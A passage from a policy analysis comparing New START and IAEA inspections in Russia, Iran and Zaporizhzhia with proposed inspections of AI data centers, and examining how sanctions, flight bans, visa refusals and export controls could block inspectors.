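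Russia's emphasis changed in November. On November 11, with the Cairo meeting approaching, Ryabkov said that inspections would be discussed there but were "certainly not the main issue," according to TASS's *Settling inspections within New START is hardly possible in short term*. He presented the converted American launchers and bombers as a more important subject. *Russia Delays Meeting on New START* (Bugos, 2022) reports that when Russia called the meeting off, the technical reasons he gave concerned alleged American failures to carry out the treaty fully. By early December, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov was saying it was impossible to discuss "strategic stability today while ignoring everything that is happening in Ukraine," according to the Arms Control Association.

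The conversion dispute probably does not explain the original decision, because Russia had raised it for years while inspections continued. The National Intelligence Council judged in August that none of Russia's complaints about how the United States carried out the treaty was serious enough for Moscow to use the halt in inspections as leverage for concessions.

By February 2023 Russia had openly made inspections depend on the war. On the 8th its ministry said that any concessions to Washington on the treaty would be "unjustified, untimely, and inappropriate" until the United States gave up its hostile policy. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that in his speech on the 21st, Putin said treaty activities could resume only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and France and Britain joined arms control talks. Removing the airspace and payment barriers would have met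 neither condition.

Russian officials also said that Ukraine had tried, with American help, to strike bases covered by the treaty, and they called requests to inspect those bases "insane" and "openly cynical," Bugos reported. Any government would find it hard to invite foreign officers onto a base while their country was helping an enemy attack it. But Ukraine first struck Engels in December 2022, four months after Russia had closed its sites. The attacks therefore cannot have prompted the decision in August, though they can help explain why Russia kept the bases closed and may have confirmed fears it already had.

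Outside experts mostly attributed Russia's actions to the war in Ukraine, though they disagreed about how it had affected the treaty. Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, thought Russia had probably tried to use New START as leverage to make the United States stop supporting Ukraine. Andrey Baklitskiy, a Russian arms control researcher, wrote that arms control was no longer insulated from the wider relationship, and called the suspension "a political decision." Both were writing about the suspension in February 2023, so their remarks are weaker evidence about Russia's refusal the previous August.

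Russia's motives may have changed. In August 2022 it had a practical problem, a political grievance and a reason to keep Americans away from its bases, and each gave it grounds to refuse. By the following February Russian officials were treating the practical problem as minor and no longer said that solving it would be enough.

### What a Russian request would have shown

Russia could have tested its main claim by announcing an inspection in the United States, which it had last done in 2020, according to The Washington Times (2023). Little can be inferred about Russia's motive from the lack of announcements up to June 2022, because both sides had agreed to pause inspections. For almost a year afterwards, until Washington revoked the inspectors' visas in June 2023, the United States was offering to receive Russian teams, but none asked to come.

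Each possible result would have given the two governments something more definite to discuss:

| Result of a Russian request | What it would have shown | Effect on Russia's case |
|---|---|---|
| The team reaches its American point of entry | The restrictions did not prevent an inspection | Russia loses its main argument for parity |
| The United States rejects the flight plan or turns the team back | Washington was blocking a right under the treaty | Russia can show a breach and consider a countermeasure |
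| An American ally refuses passage | The allies' bans closed that particular route | Russia can ask Washington to intervene or offer another route |
| Nobody will accept payment for fuel | Sanctions, or banks' fear of them, were hampering inspections | Russia can say that Washington must arrange payment |

A successful trip would also have let Russian inspectors look at the converted bombers or submarine launchers, if they chose a base that had them. This would have been a considerable benefit to a government that believed the United States was 97 launchers and bombers over the limit.

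Russia had some understandable reasons not to request an inspection, though none made a request impossible. A refused landing or a stranded airplane would have been embarrassing, and Russian officials preferred to settle the arrangements on paper first. Before 8 August, sending a team would have made it harder to argue that COVID-19 required both sides to wait. After that date, Russia would have had to explain why it was inspecting American bases while keeping its own closed.

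The absence of a request is therefore some evidence that Russia did not badly want to inspect, but it is not conclusive. A government that did would probably have asked at least once, if only to put a refusal on record, though a cautious one might have waited for assurances, as Ryabkov said Russia was doing. His explanation fits the autumn of 2022 fairly well, but it is much harder to accept after Russia called off the meeting where it could have obtained those assurances.

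Because the United States had to approve the flight plan in advance, a Russian team waiting in Kamchatka could have learned before takeoff whether its flight would be allowed.

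## International inspectors in wartime: Iran and Zaporizhzhia

Under New START, every inspector worked for the host's main rival, so Russia could close its bases and say this evened up the two sides' access. An inspector from an international body belongs to neither side, which is one reason some proposals for an AI agreement include an international inspectorate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based organization linked to the United Nations, has had to move staff in and out of two war zones since 2022.

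In Ukraine, IAEA teams stay at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russia occupies. They work mainly on nuclear safety, so they are not strictly arms control inspectors, but they face similar problems of travel and consent. In Iran, the agency's inspectors check that nuclear material is not used for weapons. Iran must accept these checks, known as safeguards, as a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974.

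### Crossing the front line to Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces took the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022, and the IAEA has kept a small team there since that September. Until early 2025, each new team crossed the front line from Ukrainian-held territory, as World Nuclear News explained in *Grossi*.

Teams could cross the front line only if both armies cooperated. According to Nuclear Engineering International, when the 19th team arrived in 2024, the Russian Defense Ministry said a ceasefire had held along the observers' whole route from a destroyed bridge. Russian soldiers and National Guard troops protected the four experts on their way to the plant. Either government could have stopped the trip without openly refusing it, by not promising to hold its fire. Even so, the system worked for more than two years, and the IAEA's *Update 258* (2024) records the 25th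 team crossing the line.

The rotation of IAEA teams at Zaporizhzhia broke down in the winter of 2024–25. In December 2024 a drone badly damaged an IAEA vehicle during a rotation, according to the IAEA's *Update 279*. The next team was due to take over on 5 February 2025 but could not get through. Ukrinform's *IAEA postpones mission rotation at Zaporizhzhia NPP over lack of security guarantees* reported that Ukraine blamed Russia for not giving security guarantees. A week later the agency tried again but called off the attempt because of intense fighting.

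Russia's Foreign Ministry said Ukrainian troops had kept the new team from reaching the agreed meeting point. It added that the convoy taking the outgoing experts back to the plant had then come under drone and mortar attack, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Ukraine blamed Russia, and the IAEA did not say who was responsible.

According to IAEA's *Update 274* (2025), both governments had given the agency written assurances that the February trip would be safe. In a battle zone, such assurances protect a team only if every nearby unit honors them. Ryabkov had also wanted written assurances, for Russian inspection flights through allied airspace. They would have been more reliable for those flights because nobody was fighting along the route.

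### The dispute over the Russian route

On 1 March 2025 a replacement team reached the plant through Russian-held territory for the first time. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, said the team had travelled "through Russian territory." An editor's note in Ukrainska Pravda's *IAEA conducts rotation at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant without Ukraine's approval* (2025) corrected this to "Russian-occupied territory of Ukraine."

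The wording mattered because a government normally decides who may enter its country. Most states regard the plant and the land around it as Ukrainian. A team that arrives from the Russian side needs Russia's permission but can get in without Ukraine's, which suits Russia's claim to the region. In a letter to Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, the Ukrainian energy minister insisted that teams use only routes agreed with Kyiv, through land under Ukraine's full control. He also complained that Ukraine no longer had reliable information about who was at the plant, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine's *Rotation of IAEA Experts at ZNPP* (2025).

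Ukraine's Foreign Ministry sent the agency a protest note. The ministry refused to call the journey a rotation and described it as a humanitarian evacuation of people in danger. According to Babel's *The IAEA observers rotated at the Zaporizhzhia NPP*, the ministry said Ukraine had offered a safe and legal route, but Moscow would guarantee the experts' safety only if they left through occupied territory. If this is right, Russia gained control of the route by making the alternative too dangerous.

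Grossi replied that the decision was "an exception" and that he had made it only to protect his staff. The outgoing experts had been at the plant for more than 80 days, well over twice the usual stay, and two attempts to replace them had failed.

The exception has since become normal practice. In September 2026, Rosatom head Aleksey Likhachev said that the 35th rotation would go through Russian territory "as before," for safety, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva. Rotations have also become less frequent. Up to March 2025, a new team arrived about every five weeks on average. Over the next 18 months, the average was about every ten weeks, if the September rotation went ahead as planned. This may be because the journey is harder or because the agency has chosen to keep its teams there longer.

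Russian control has not made the trip safe from the war either. In August 2026 Likhachev said that Ukrainian forces had disrupted a rotation. RT reported his claim without a Ukrainian response. On 13 November Kommersant reported that Likhachev and Grossi had agreed on another rotation for the following week.

### What inspectors could reach in Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors see it. The inspectors never saw it, because Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and they ended two days later.

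The IAEA stopped its inspections, with Iran's agreement, when the attacks began. By the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 2 July President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met.

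Grossi answered that the safeguards agreement was still in force and that Iran had no right to suspend it. On 9 September he and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. The agency then announced inspections at four undamaged facilities in Tehran and seven more inspections at undamaged facilities in Isfahan. Iran at first let inspectors into only a research reactor in Tehran, and access to other facilities followed slowly.

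Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, of which 13 escaped damage in June 2025. The table shows which ones inspectors reached.

| Period | Facilities that inspectors reached |
|---|---|
| 13 June to 26 August 2025 | None |
| 27 August to 12 November 2025 | Bushehr nuclear power plant and four undamaged facilities in Tehran |
| 13 November 2025 to 27 February 2026 | The remaining undamaged facilities, except one under construction |
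| 28 February to 31 May 2026 | None |
| June to mid-November 2026 | Bushehr only |

Inspectors have not seen any of the other nine facilities since the attacks. Before June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. The IAEA no longer knows where this uranium is.

The second gap in the table began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June, Grossi said an interim peace accord between Washington and Tehran gave his inspectors access, but Al-Monitor's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reported that Iran had indicated key sites would stay closed until a final deal. By November the talks were deadlocked, and inspectors had returned only to Bushehr.

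### War, closed airspace, sanctions and refusal

Iran closed its airspace when the attacks began in June 2025 and reopened it in stages over the next few weeks. This must have complicated the inspectors' departure, but the agency said it withdrew them for their safety. Closed airspace cannot explain their long absence from sites such as Isfahan afterwards. Inspectors entered Iran to visit Bushehr in August 2025 and again in June and September 2026, so the remaining obstacles to visiting those other sites were inside the country.

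The attacks had a much greater effect. Twice they ended all inspections within a day, and they left buildings and tunnels that may have been dangerous to enter. But Iran also withheld cooperation that did not require anyone to enter a damaged building. It never sent the agency a written report on the uranium at the bombed sites, although the safeguards agreement requires one. The agency offered to start examining the new Isfahan plant's design at another location, such as the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organization in Tehran. Iran did not arrange this either, according to the IAEA's February 2026 report.

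Events at Bushehr suggest inspections can resume fairly soon after an attack if Iran wants them to. In spring 2026, strikes damaged a structure about 350 meters from the reactor. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that inspectors were at the plant from 1 to 3 June. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, Tehran keeps Bushehr open at Russia's insistence. This is plausible, since Russia built the plant and supplies its fuel.

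UN sanctions on Iran returned on 28 September 2025, when Security Council resolutions from 2006 to 2010 came back into effect. Iran considers their return void. The number of facilities inspectors could reach rose from four to twelve by February. It should have fallen that autumn if sanctions had made it hard for inspectors to travel or pay their expenses.

The sanctions hindered inspections through their political effects. On 20 November the Board asked Grossi to report on whether Iran was obeying the restored resolutions, which require it to stop enriching uranium and to give inspectors access. Iran told him the same day that the Cairo agreement was over. Some cooperation continued, and inspectors reached two more undamaged sites the following February.

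Iran's own decisions were therefore the main reason the bombed sites stayed closed after the fighting stopped. In November 2025 Iran told the agency that any cooperation depended on its Supreme National Security Council, according to the IAEA's report that month. In February 2026 Iran wrote that continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable." Grossi replied that Iran could not make cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats.

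Iran has a serious security argument. In a November 2026 statement to IAEA members, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, it said it had no solid guarantee that information from inspections would not be used for further attacks. The United States sits on the agency's Board and would see the results. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

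The argument is strongest for the missing uranium, because an inspector who found it would be giving its location to an agency whose members include a country at war with Iran. The argument is much weaker for the research reactor in Tehran, whose address is public and which inspectors had visited several times since the first attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that, according to Grossi, there was no current technical reason to keep inspectors away from the bombed facilities.

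### Rejecting individual inspectors

Iran can also object to individual inspectors. Under New START, a government could reject an inspector on only three grounds. Iran's safeguards agreement has no such list, and the main check on abuse is that the director general can refer repeated refusals to the Board.

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors. Grossi (2023) said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* that they made up about a third of the agency's most experienced group for Iran and had unique knowledge of enrichment technology. He called the move "disproportionate and unprecedented," but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

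Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023) cites a diplomat in Vienna who said that Iran had removed all the French and German inspectors and that the team already had no American or British members. Iran's Foreign Ministry called this retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Iran punished those governments through inspectors who worked for the IAEA rather than for them.

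In August 2025 Iran rejected two more inspectors, this time for their own conduct. After visiting the underground enrichment plant at Fordow in May, they had taken to Vienna some pages describing its interior that should have stayed at the site. The agency returned the pages 12 days after the inspection and said it regretted the mistake, but it considered the rejection unjustified because, in its view, the incident had not breached confidentiality. Under New START, Russia or the United States might well have removed an inspector for something similar.

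### National and international inspectors compared

The same four questions apply to all three cases:

| | New START | IAEA in Iran | IAEA at Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants entry? | The inspected party, which must admit listed inspectors | Iran, which must admit inspectors but can reject individuals | Russia in practice, although Ukraine claims the right |
| Who controls the route? | The inspected party in its own airspace, transit states elsewhere | Iran inside the country, transit states elsewhere | Both armies on the front-line route, Russia on the present one |
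| Who pays? | Mostly the inspecting party, with some help from its hosts | The IAEA, from its members' contributions | The IAEA, from its members' contributions |
| Can a state answer a blocked visit by blocking another? | Yes, by closing its own sites or refusing visas | Not directly, as Iran has no inspectors for others to block | Ukraine could shut out IAEA teams elsewhere, but has not |

The last row shows the greatest advantage of an international body, which is that a state does not hurt its opponent by shutting out the inspectors. Under New START, each refusal deprived the other side of inspections. Russia closed its sites in 2022, the United States eventually revoked the Russian inspectors' visas, and then neither could inspect the other. Ukraine could have retaliated in a similar way in March 2025, because the IAEA also kept teams at Chornobyl and at three working Ukrainian power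 plants. It protested about the Russian route but let those teams carry on. Expelling them would not have hurt Russia, although Ukraine had little reason to do so anyway, as it had asked for the teams and wanted their help.

Without reciprocity, a government also cannot make the parity argument. Iran had no right to inspect American nuclear plants, so it could not claim that closed airspace kept its inspectors out of them. It had to defend its refusal on security grounds, which other governments could judge on their merits. But reciprocity also gives a government a reason to keep its own sites open, and Iran gets no inspections in return for admitting the IAEA.

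An international agency also has less trouble with visas and flights. New START inspectors had to be citizens of the country that sent them, so a rule against Russian passports or Russian aircraft could affect a whole team. The IAEA recruits from many countries and can use any airline that still flies to its destination, so it can replace an inspector who cannot get a transit visa. But it may lose rare expertise if the host starts choosing inspectors by nationality, as the events of 2023 showed.

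Payments are simpler as well. The agency does not depend on the host country's banks, and American sanctions rules on Iran include a standing permission for its official business. New START inspectors never had such a permission in the rules on Russia. But the United States is the agency's largest contributor and could withhold funds in a dispute. The agency also relies on voluntary donations for its aid to Ukraine. By March 2025, 30 countries and the European Union had contributed, and the agency still needed €22 million for equipment and other assistance.

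None of this helps inspectors when the host refuses them entry or fighting blocks their way. When a government blocks its inspectors, the IAEA can report it to the Board, which can refer the matter to the Security Council. The Board referred Iran in September 2026 with 23 votes in favor (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). It was the first such referral of Iran in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members, including Russia and the United States, can veto them.

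In October Grossi told the Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation," according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). He then proposed that inspectors return in small technical steps. News.at's *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab* (2026) reported on 13 November that Iran had answered that even talks about resuming inspections were impossible in the current security situation.

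## How sanctions and travel bans would affect data center inspections

No agreement in force in December 2026 gives one state the right to inspect another's data centers. The United States and China, where companies develop most of the leading AI systems, have so far agreed mainly to talk. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The United States proposed incident alerts that month, but the talks did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military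 AI*, 2026).

Data center inspections therefore exist only in proposals. Many of the restrictions that would hinder them, however, are already law.

### What inspectors would do at a data center

Companies train and run AI systems on specialized chips, and large data centers hold thousands of them. An AI agreement might limit the number of chips, ban training above a certain scale, or require safety tests before a company releases a system. To check compliance, inspectors would have to determine what hardware a data center contains and how it has been used.

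*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organization RAND, describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance, which it calls layers. One uses security features inside the chips. Another uses externally attached taps that record samples of the data passing between chips, and a third uses external sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies.

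Even the technical layers would need visitors. Their main tasks would be:

- Counting and identifying chips. Inspectors would compare serial numbers with a declared register and could follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction.
- Checking seals and monitoring devices. Many of these would be tamper-evident, which means that opening them leaves traces, and somebody has to come and look for the traces.
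- Taking records. These could include power readings, camera footage and samples of data traffic.
- Comparing declared work with actual work. Inspectors could re-run random pieces of a declared training job on chips they trust and see whether the results match. Power readings could show whether the site's chips had done more work than the operator declared.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes a check that a site's total computing power is below the agreed limit, and treats New START's few, highly structured inspections as a possible model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors would preferably install their own cameras, and both sides would monitor the entrances so nobody could carry chips in or out unseen.

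Some of the methods are closer to use than others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Baker and colleagues think operators could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve several hard problems. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), which has both Chinese and Western contributors, also concludes that arrangements acceptable to both countries need more research and testing.

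Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, examine several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Baker and colleagues report that one of their ideas is to physically isolate volunteer auditors so that they cannot pass on what they learn. Isolation would make it safer for a company to show auditors its secrets, but it would also make travel more important, because an isolated auditor needs a replacement who can get into the country.

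The most detailed timetable comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Its draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, covers any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft includes these figures:

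| Provision | Proposed figure |
|---|---|
| First register of chip clusters | Within 120 days of entry into force |
| Updated register | At least every 90 days |
| Notice before anyone moves AI chips | At least 14 days |
| Travel time to a site from an airport with scheduled international flights | Within 12 hours, offered as an example |
| Routine checks on how declared sites use their chips | Continuous |
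| Access for a challenge inspection of a suspected site | Within 24 hours of the decision to inspect |
| Challenge inspections on one party's territory | At most 20 a year |

The draft's 20 challenge inspections a year are close to New START's 18, and its 24-hour limit matches the longest that New START's hosts could take to bring a team to a base. But the draft's 24 hours start only after its governing council has approved the inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. Both the inspected party and the party requesting the inspection would also have to approve the inspectors.

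Unusually, the draft requires an operator to switch off a site's chips if the technical agency decides that it cannot tell whether the site is using them for banned work. A country that kept inspectors out would therefore risk losing the use of its own data centers, whereas Russia gave up nothing comparable when it closed its missile bases to inspectors. This is a strong incentive to admit inspectors, but either council member could veto the agency's decision, and inspectors might have to be there to confirm that the chips were off.

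### How data centers differ from missile bases

A New START inspector could answer the main question at a base by counting the reentry vehicles on one missile, but no inspector can tell from looking at a chip what it was computing the day before.

An operator can also save and stop a forbidden training job within minutes, run something harmless on the same chips, and resume the job after the inspectors leave. It can even move the job to another data center. The data needed to resume training a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) might take up about 14 terabytes, which would take about 19 minutes to send over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. A freeze on movements like New START's would be of little use here unless it also covered the site's network cables.

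Some banned training runs could finish before inspectors arrived. The institute's draft bans runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need two years to reach that total. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would need about 28 hours. A New START team that gave the minimum notice could take 60 hours to reach a base. A run a hundred times larger would occupy the 10,000 chips for almost four months, long enough for several visits.

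The chips are much harder to hide than the work they do. Ten thousand chips fill 1,250 servers of about 130 kilograms each, which together weigh more than 160 tonnes, not counting power and cooling equipment. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data center of that size from its construction and electricity use. They are unsure whether clusters of 1,000 chips could be found, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

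These differences change how much a delay weakens an inspection. A data center operator needs only a few hours to stop forbidden work, so a week's warning mainly helps an operator that also wants to move chips, repair a broken seal or forge records.

A long absence is more serious, though easier to recover from than in the missile case. If monitoring devices kept working while inspectors were away, the next team could check the seals and read the record of the whole period. The missed visits would then delay the discovery of a violation but not prevent it. But Baker and colleagues suggest keeping many such devices off the internet, to assure the host that they are not sending its secrets abroad. The records would then stay in the building until an inspector came, and by that time the operator might have finished training a forbidden system and copied it elsewhere.

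A missile base belongs to the government that signed the treaty, but most data centers belong to companies. The building, the chips and the data may have three separate owners, perhaps from three countries. A government would need domestic legislation to let foreign inspectors in, as the United States did for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Companies may resist inspections. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The paper recommends inspecting only the largest data centers and designing the inspections to protect trade secrets. Inspecting fewer sites would also reduce the number of trips that a crisis could interrupt.

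### Flight bans in a US-China crisis

If the United States and China had agreed to inspect each other's data centers, and a crisis over Taiwan then led each to impose every restriction short of war, flights would probably be among the first things they cut. In a much smaller dispute in January 2022, the United States suspended 44 flights by Chinese airlines after China had canceled American ones under its COVID-19 rules.

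A ban limited to the two countries' own airlines would inconvenience inspectors. They could still change planes in Seoul, Tokyo or Singapore if those governments had not joined the ban and each inspector could meet the transit rules.

Chinese inspectors could still fly to the United States if American allies closed their airspace to Chinese aircraft, as many did to Russian ones in 2022. An inspection airplane could leave Shanghai, pass between Japan's southern islands over strips of open sea and cross the Pacific to San Francisco. The journey is a little over 10,000 kilometers, which many airliners can fly nonstop. From there the team could reach Virginia or Texas through American airspace alone. American teams could fly the same route in reverse.

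The greater danger on this route would be military. In a Taiwan crisis, the two navies would probably gather in the waters east of China, and either side might warn civilian aircraft to stay away. Even with a treaty exception for inspectors, a missile crew could misidentify their plane and shoot it down.

Inspectors would depend on the host country to reach inland sites. China has encouraged companies to build data centers in its western and northern provinces, where electricity is cheaper, and a team landing in Shanghai would need a domestic flight to reach them. The institute suggests in its draft that every site should be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international service. A site in Inner Mongolia could stop meeting this standard from one month to the next if the last foreign airline stopped flying to the regional capital.

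Continuous checks would also require far more travel than New START, under which each side had at most 180 inspector arrivals a year. If 60 data centers each had four foreign inspectors who changed every two months, the inspecting party would have to bring in 1,440 people a year. They could normally take commercial flights, but during a flight ban the inspecting party would need a regular government air service, which the host would have to clear week after week.

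### Visa refusals for engineers

Data center inspections would depend on a few specialists more than New START inspections did. Inspectors would have to judge whether a record of network traffic fits the training job a company has declared, and whether someone wrote the code to mislead them. Far fewer people can do this than can read serial numbers and photograph seals.

A government could therefore seriously weaken inspections by refusing a few visas. Suppose a party listed 300 inspectors, of whom only 30 could audit training code. The host could reject those 30 and still say it had accepted 90% of the list, but the other party would have nobody to do the hardest part of the job. Iran did something similar to the IAEA in 2023.

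Existing US law makes such refusals likely even without bad faith. Consular officers can refuse a visa to anyone they reasonably suspect of coming to evade export controls on technology or sensitive information. A Chinese engineer who understands the design of large training runs and is coming to inspect one would easily raise that suspicion. Extra security checks on such applicants can take weeks. The US government has also defined security risks broadly. In May 2020 it barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that it associated with China's military, though the measure covered student and exchange visas and would not by itself have stopped official inspectors.

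China has comparable powers. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 allows it to refuse visas to people on its sanctions lists, turn them away at the border and deport them. American engineers might also hesitate to go unless the agreement granted them immunity. In 2023 China widened its legal definition of espionage to cover documents and data related to national security, which could easily include an inspector's notes.

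The sending country may be just as reluctant to let its inspectors travel. Press reports in early 2025 said that Chinese authorities were discouraging leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs from visiting the United States, fearing they would reveal secrets or be detained. The fear about secrets could also apply to inspectors, since an engineer who knows enough to inspect an American data center probably also knows a good deal about Chinese ones.

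Under the institute's draft, the host could exclude engineers without denying them visas. Both parties have to approve each challenge team, so the host could withhold its approval. The draft article doesn't list permitted grounds for refusal, whereas New START lists three. If the US and Chinese governments wanted to keep the inspections going, this rule would let them agree on people they both trusted, but in a crisis it would give each of them another way to block inspections.

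### Sanctions on the company that owns the site

The American bases that Russia wanted to inspect belonged to the US government, so sanctions on Russia did not apply to them. With data center inspections, a government might have sanctioned the company whose building its inspectors need to enter. For example, the United States restricted exports to Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, in March 2023, and the Pentagon put Tencent, which runs many data centers, on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025.

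The consequences depend on the type of sanction. The Pentagon's list mainly affects American military contracts and would hardly hinder an inspector. Export restrictions on a company could apply to a replacement sensor left at its site. If the Treasury froze the company's assets and banned dealings with it, American contractors might need permission to install equipment there, rent space for it or pay for electricity.

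Each government can easily exempt its own officials from its sanctions, as the United States did in its sanctions on Russia. But an inspectorate would also need private laboratories, equipment makers, insurers and banks, and some of these would refuse to deal with a sanctioned company even where the law allowed it.

China can also sanction firms whose skills inspectors would need. In October 2025 it added TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to find out how they were made, to its list of "unreliable entities" and barred Chinese organizations from giving it data. An inspectorate that had hired TechInsights to identify suspicious chips would have had to find another laboratory.

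Sanctions could discourage companies from cooperating even where every trip and payment was legal. A company that has lost its foreign customers to sanctions has little reason to welcome inspectors from the country that imposed them. It may also fear that what they find will be used against it. The draft register would record the type, number, location and, where available, serial numbers of all chips in covered clusters. If a Chinese company had bought smuggled American chips, an honest declaration could give the United States the evidence to punish it and trace its suppliers. The company might therefore hide a cluster that otherwise complied with the AI agreement, and inspectors who discovered it would have good reason to suspect that it was being used to break the agreement.

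Iran raised a similar objection when it said inspection results might help its enemies choose targets. The information here is commercial, but the inspectors' government could likewise use it for a purpose outside the agreement.

The draft treaty would itself make sanctions more likely when a violation is suspected. It lists trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans among the steps to try against a suspected violator before using force, and the article makes no exception for inspectors. Baker and colleagues also mention sanctions and export controls as possible responses to serious violations. If Washington suspected China of cheating and imposed a general visa ban on Chinese officials, the ban would keep Chinese inspectors out of the United States without stopping American inspectors from visiting the suspected site. Beijing could then close its own sites and cite parity, as Moscow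 did in 2022.

### Export controls on instruments and on what inspectors may see

Data center inspectors might need far more sophisticated equipment than New START's teams, including a supply of advanced AI chips and devices that read traffic at hundreds of gigabits per second. The chips are among the goods the United States most wants to keep from China.

Baker and colleagues propose re-running declared work on trusted clusters, small groups of computers that the inspecting party supplies, guards and operates while the host controls what information leaves the room. To set one up in China, the United States would have to send AI chips there. The exception in American export rules for the government's own official use might cover this, but officials would worry about losing the chips if relations broke down. The same rules could also obstruct a Chinese cluster in the United States. In May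 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips without permission could violate them, because Huawei had probably used American technology to make the chips. American staff might not be allowed to service a cluster that the treaty required the United States to host.

Network taps and power sensors would be less sensitive but far more numerous. According to Baker and colleagues, precise checks might require a device for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices, while one per server rack would be enough if the parties accepted larger errors. At that scale, an inspectorate would constantly be shipping replacements. A customs dispute over spare parts, which was merely a risk under New START, could leave whole rows of servers unmonitored.

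The two sides would also have to examine each other's devices for hidden functions, which could mean disclosing how the devices work. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open-source designs that both sides have vetted. Such designs should help with both trust and export law, since American export controls generally do not apply to published technology.

Export law also restricts what inspectors may learn. In the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export," even if nothing leaves the building. Examining the inside of an unreleased chip or reading certain kinds of source code could count, but walking past a row of closed servers should not, because it reveals no technical details.

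Scher and colleagues mention deemed exports as an existing tool for controlling dangerous AI research, but the same rule would complicate their own inspections. Under their draft, a company would have to disclose all its code and data before a training run of more than 10²² FLOP, and inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. An American company could therefore need an export licence before the Chinese inspector read the code. Under the usual procedure, US agencies have up to 90 days to decide on an application or send it to the president.

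The draft limits the damage by forbidding inspectors from removing data or storage devices, but inspectors would still remember what they had read. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. One such tool is confidential computing, in which a chip runs an agreed test on encrypted data and reveals only the result. Chipmakers already sell versions of it, but Baker and colleagues expect these to be hackable, so neither government could yet rely on them against the other.

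China also limits disclosure by requiring companies to get a security assessment before they send what the law calls "important data" abroad. An inspector's report to Washington might contain such data. In a crisis, officials in both countries would have strong reasons to interpret their disclosure rules strictly, and they could do so without mentioning the inspections.

### Data centers in third countries

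Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, and American companies build data centers in many countries. If an agreement covered only sites in the United States and China, either country could evade it by using data centers elsewhere. Some third countries would therefore have to host inspections as well as let inspectors pass through.

A data center in Malaysia might belong to a Singaporean company, contain American chips and serve Chinese customers. If the United States and China were the only parties to the agreement, Malaysia would have no duty to admit inspectors from either country. Its visa, customs and privacy laws would apply, and it could admit inspectors from only one of the two countries.

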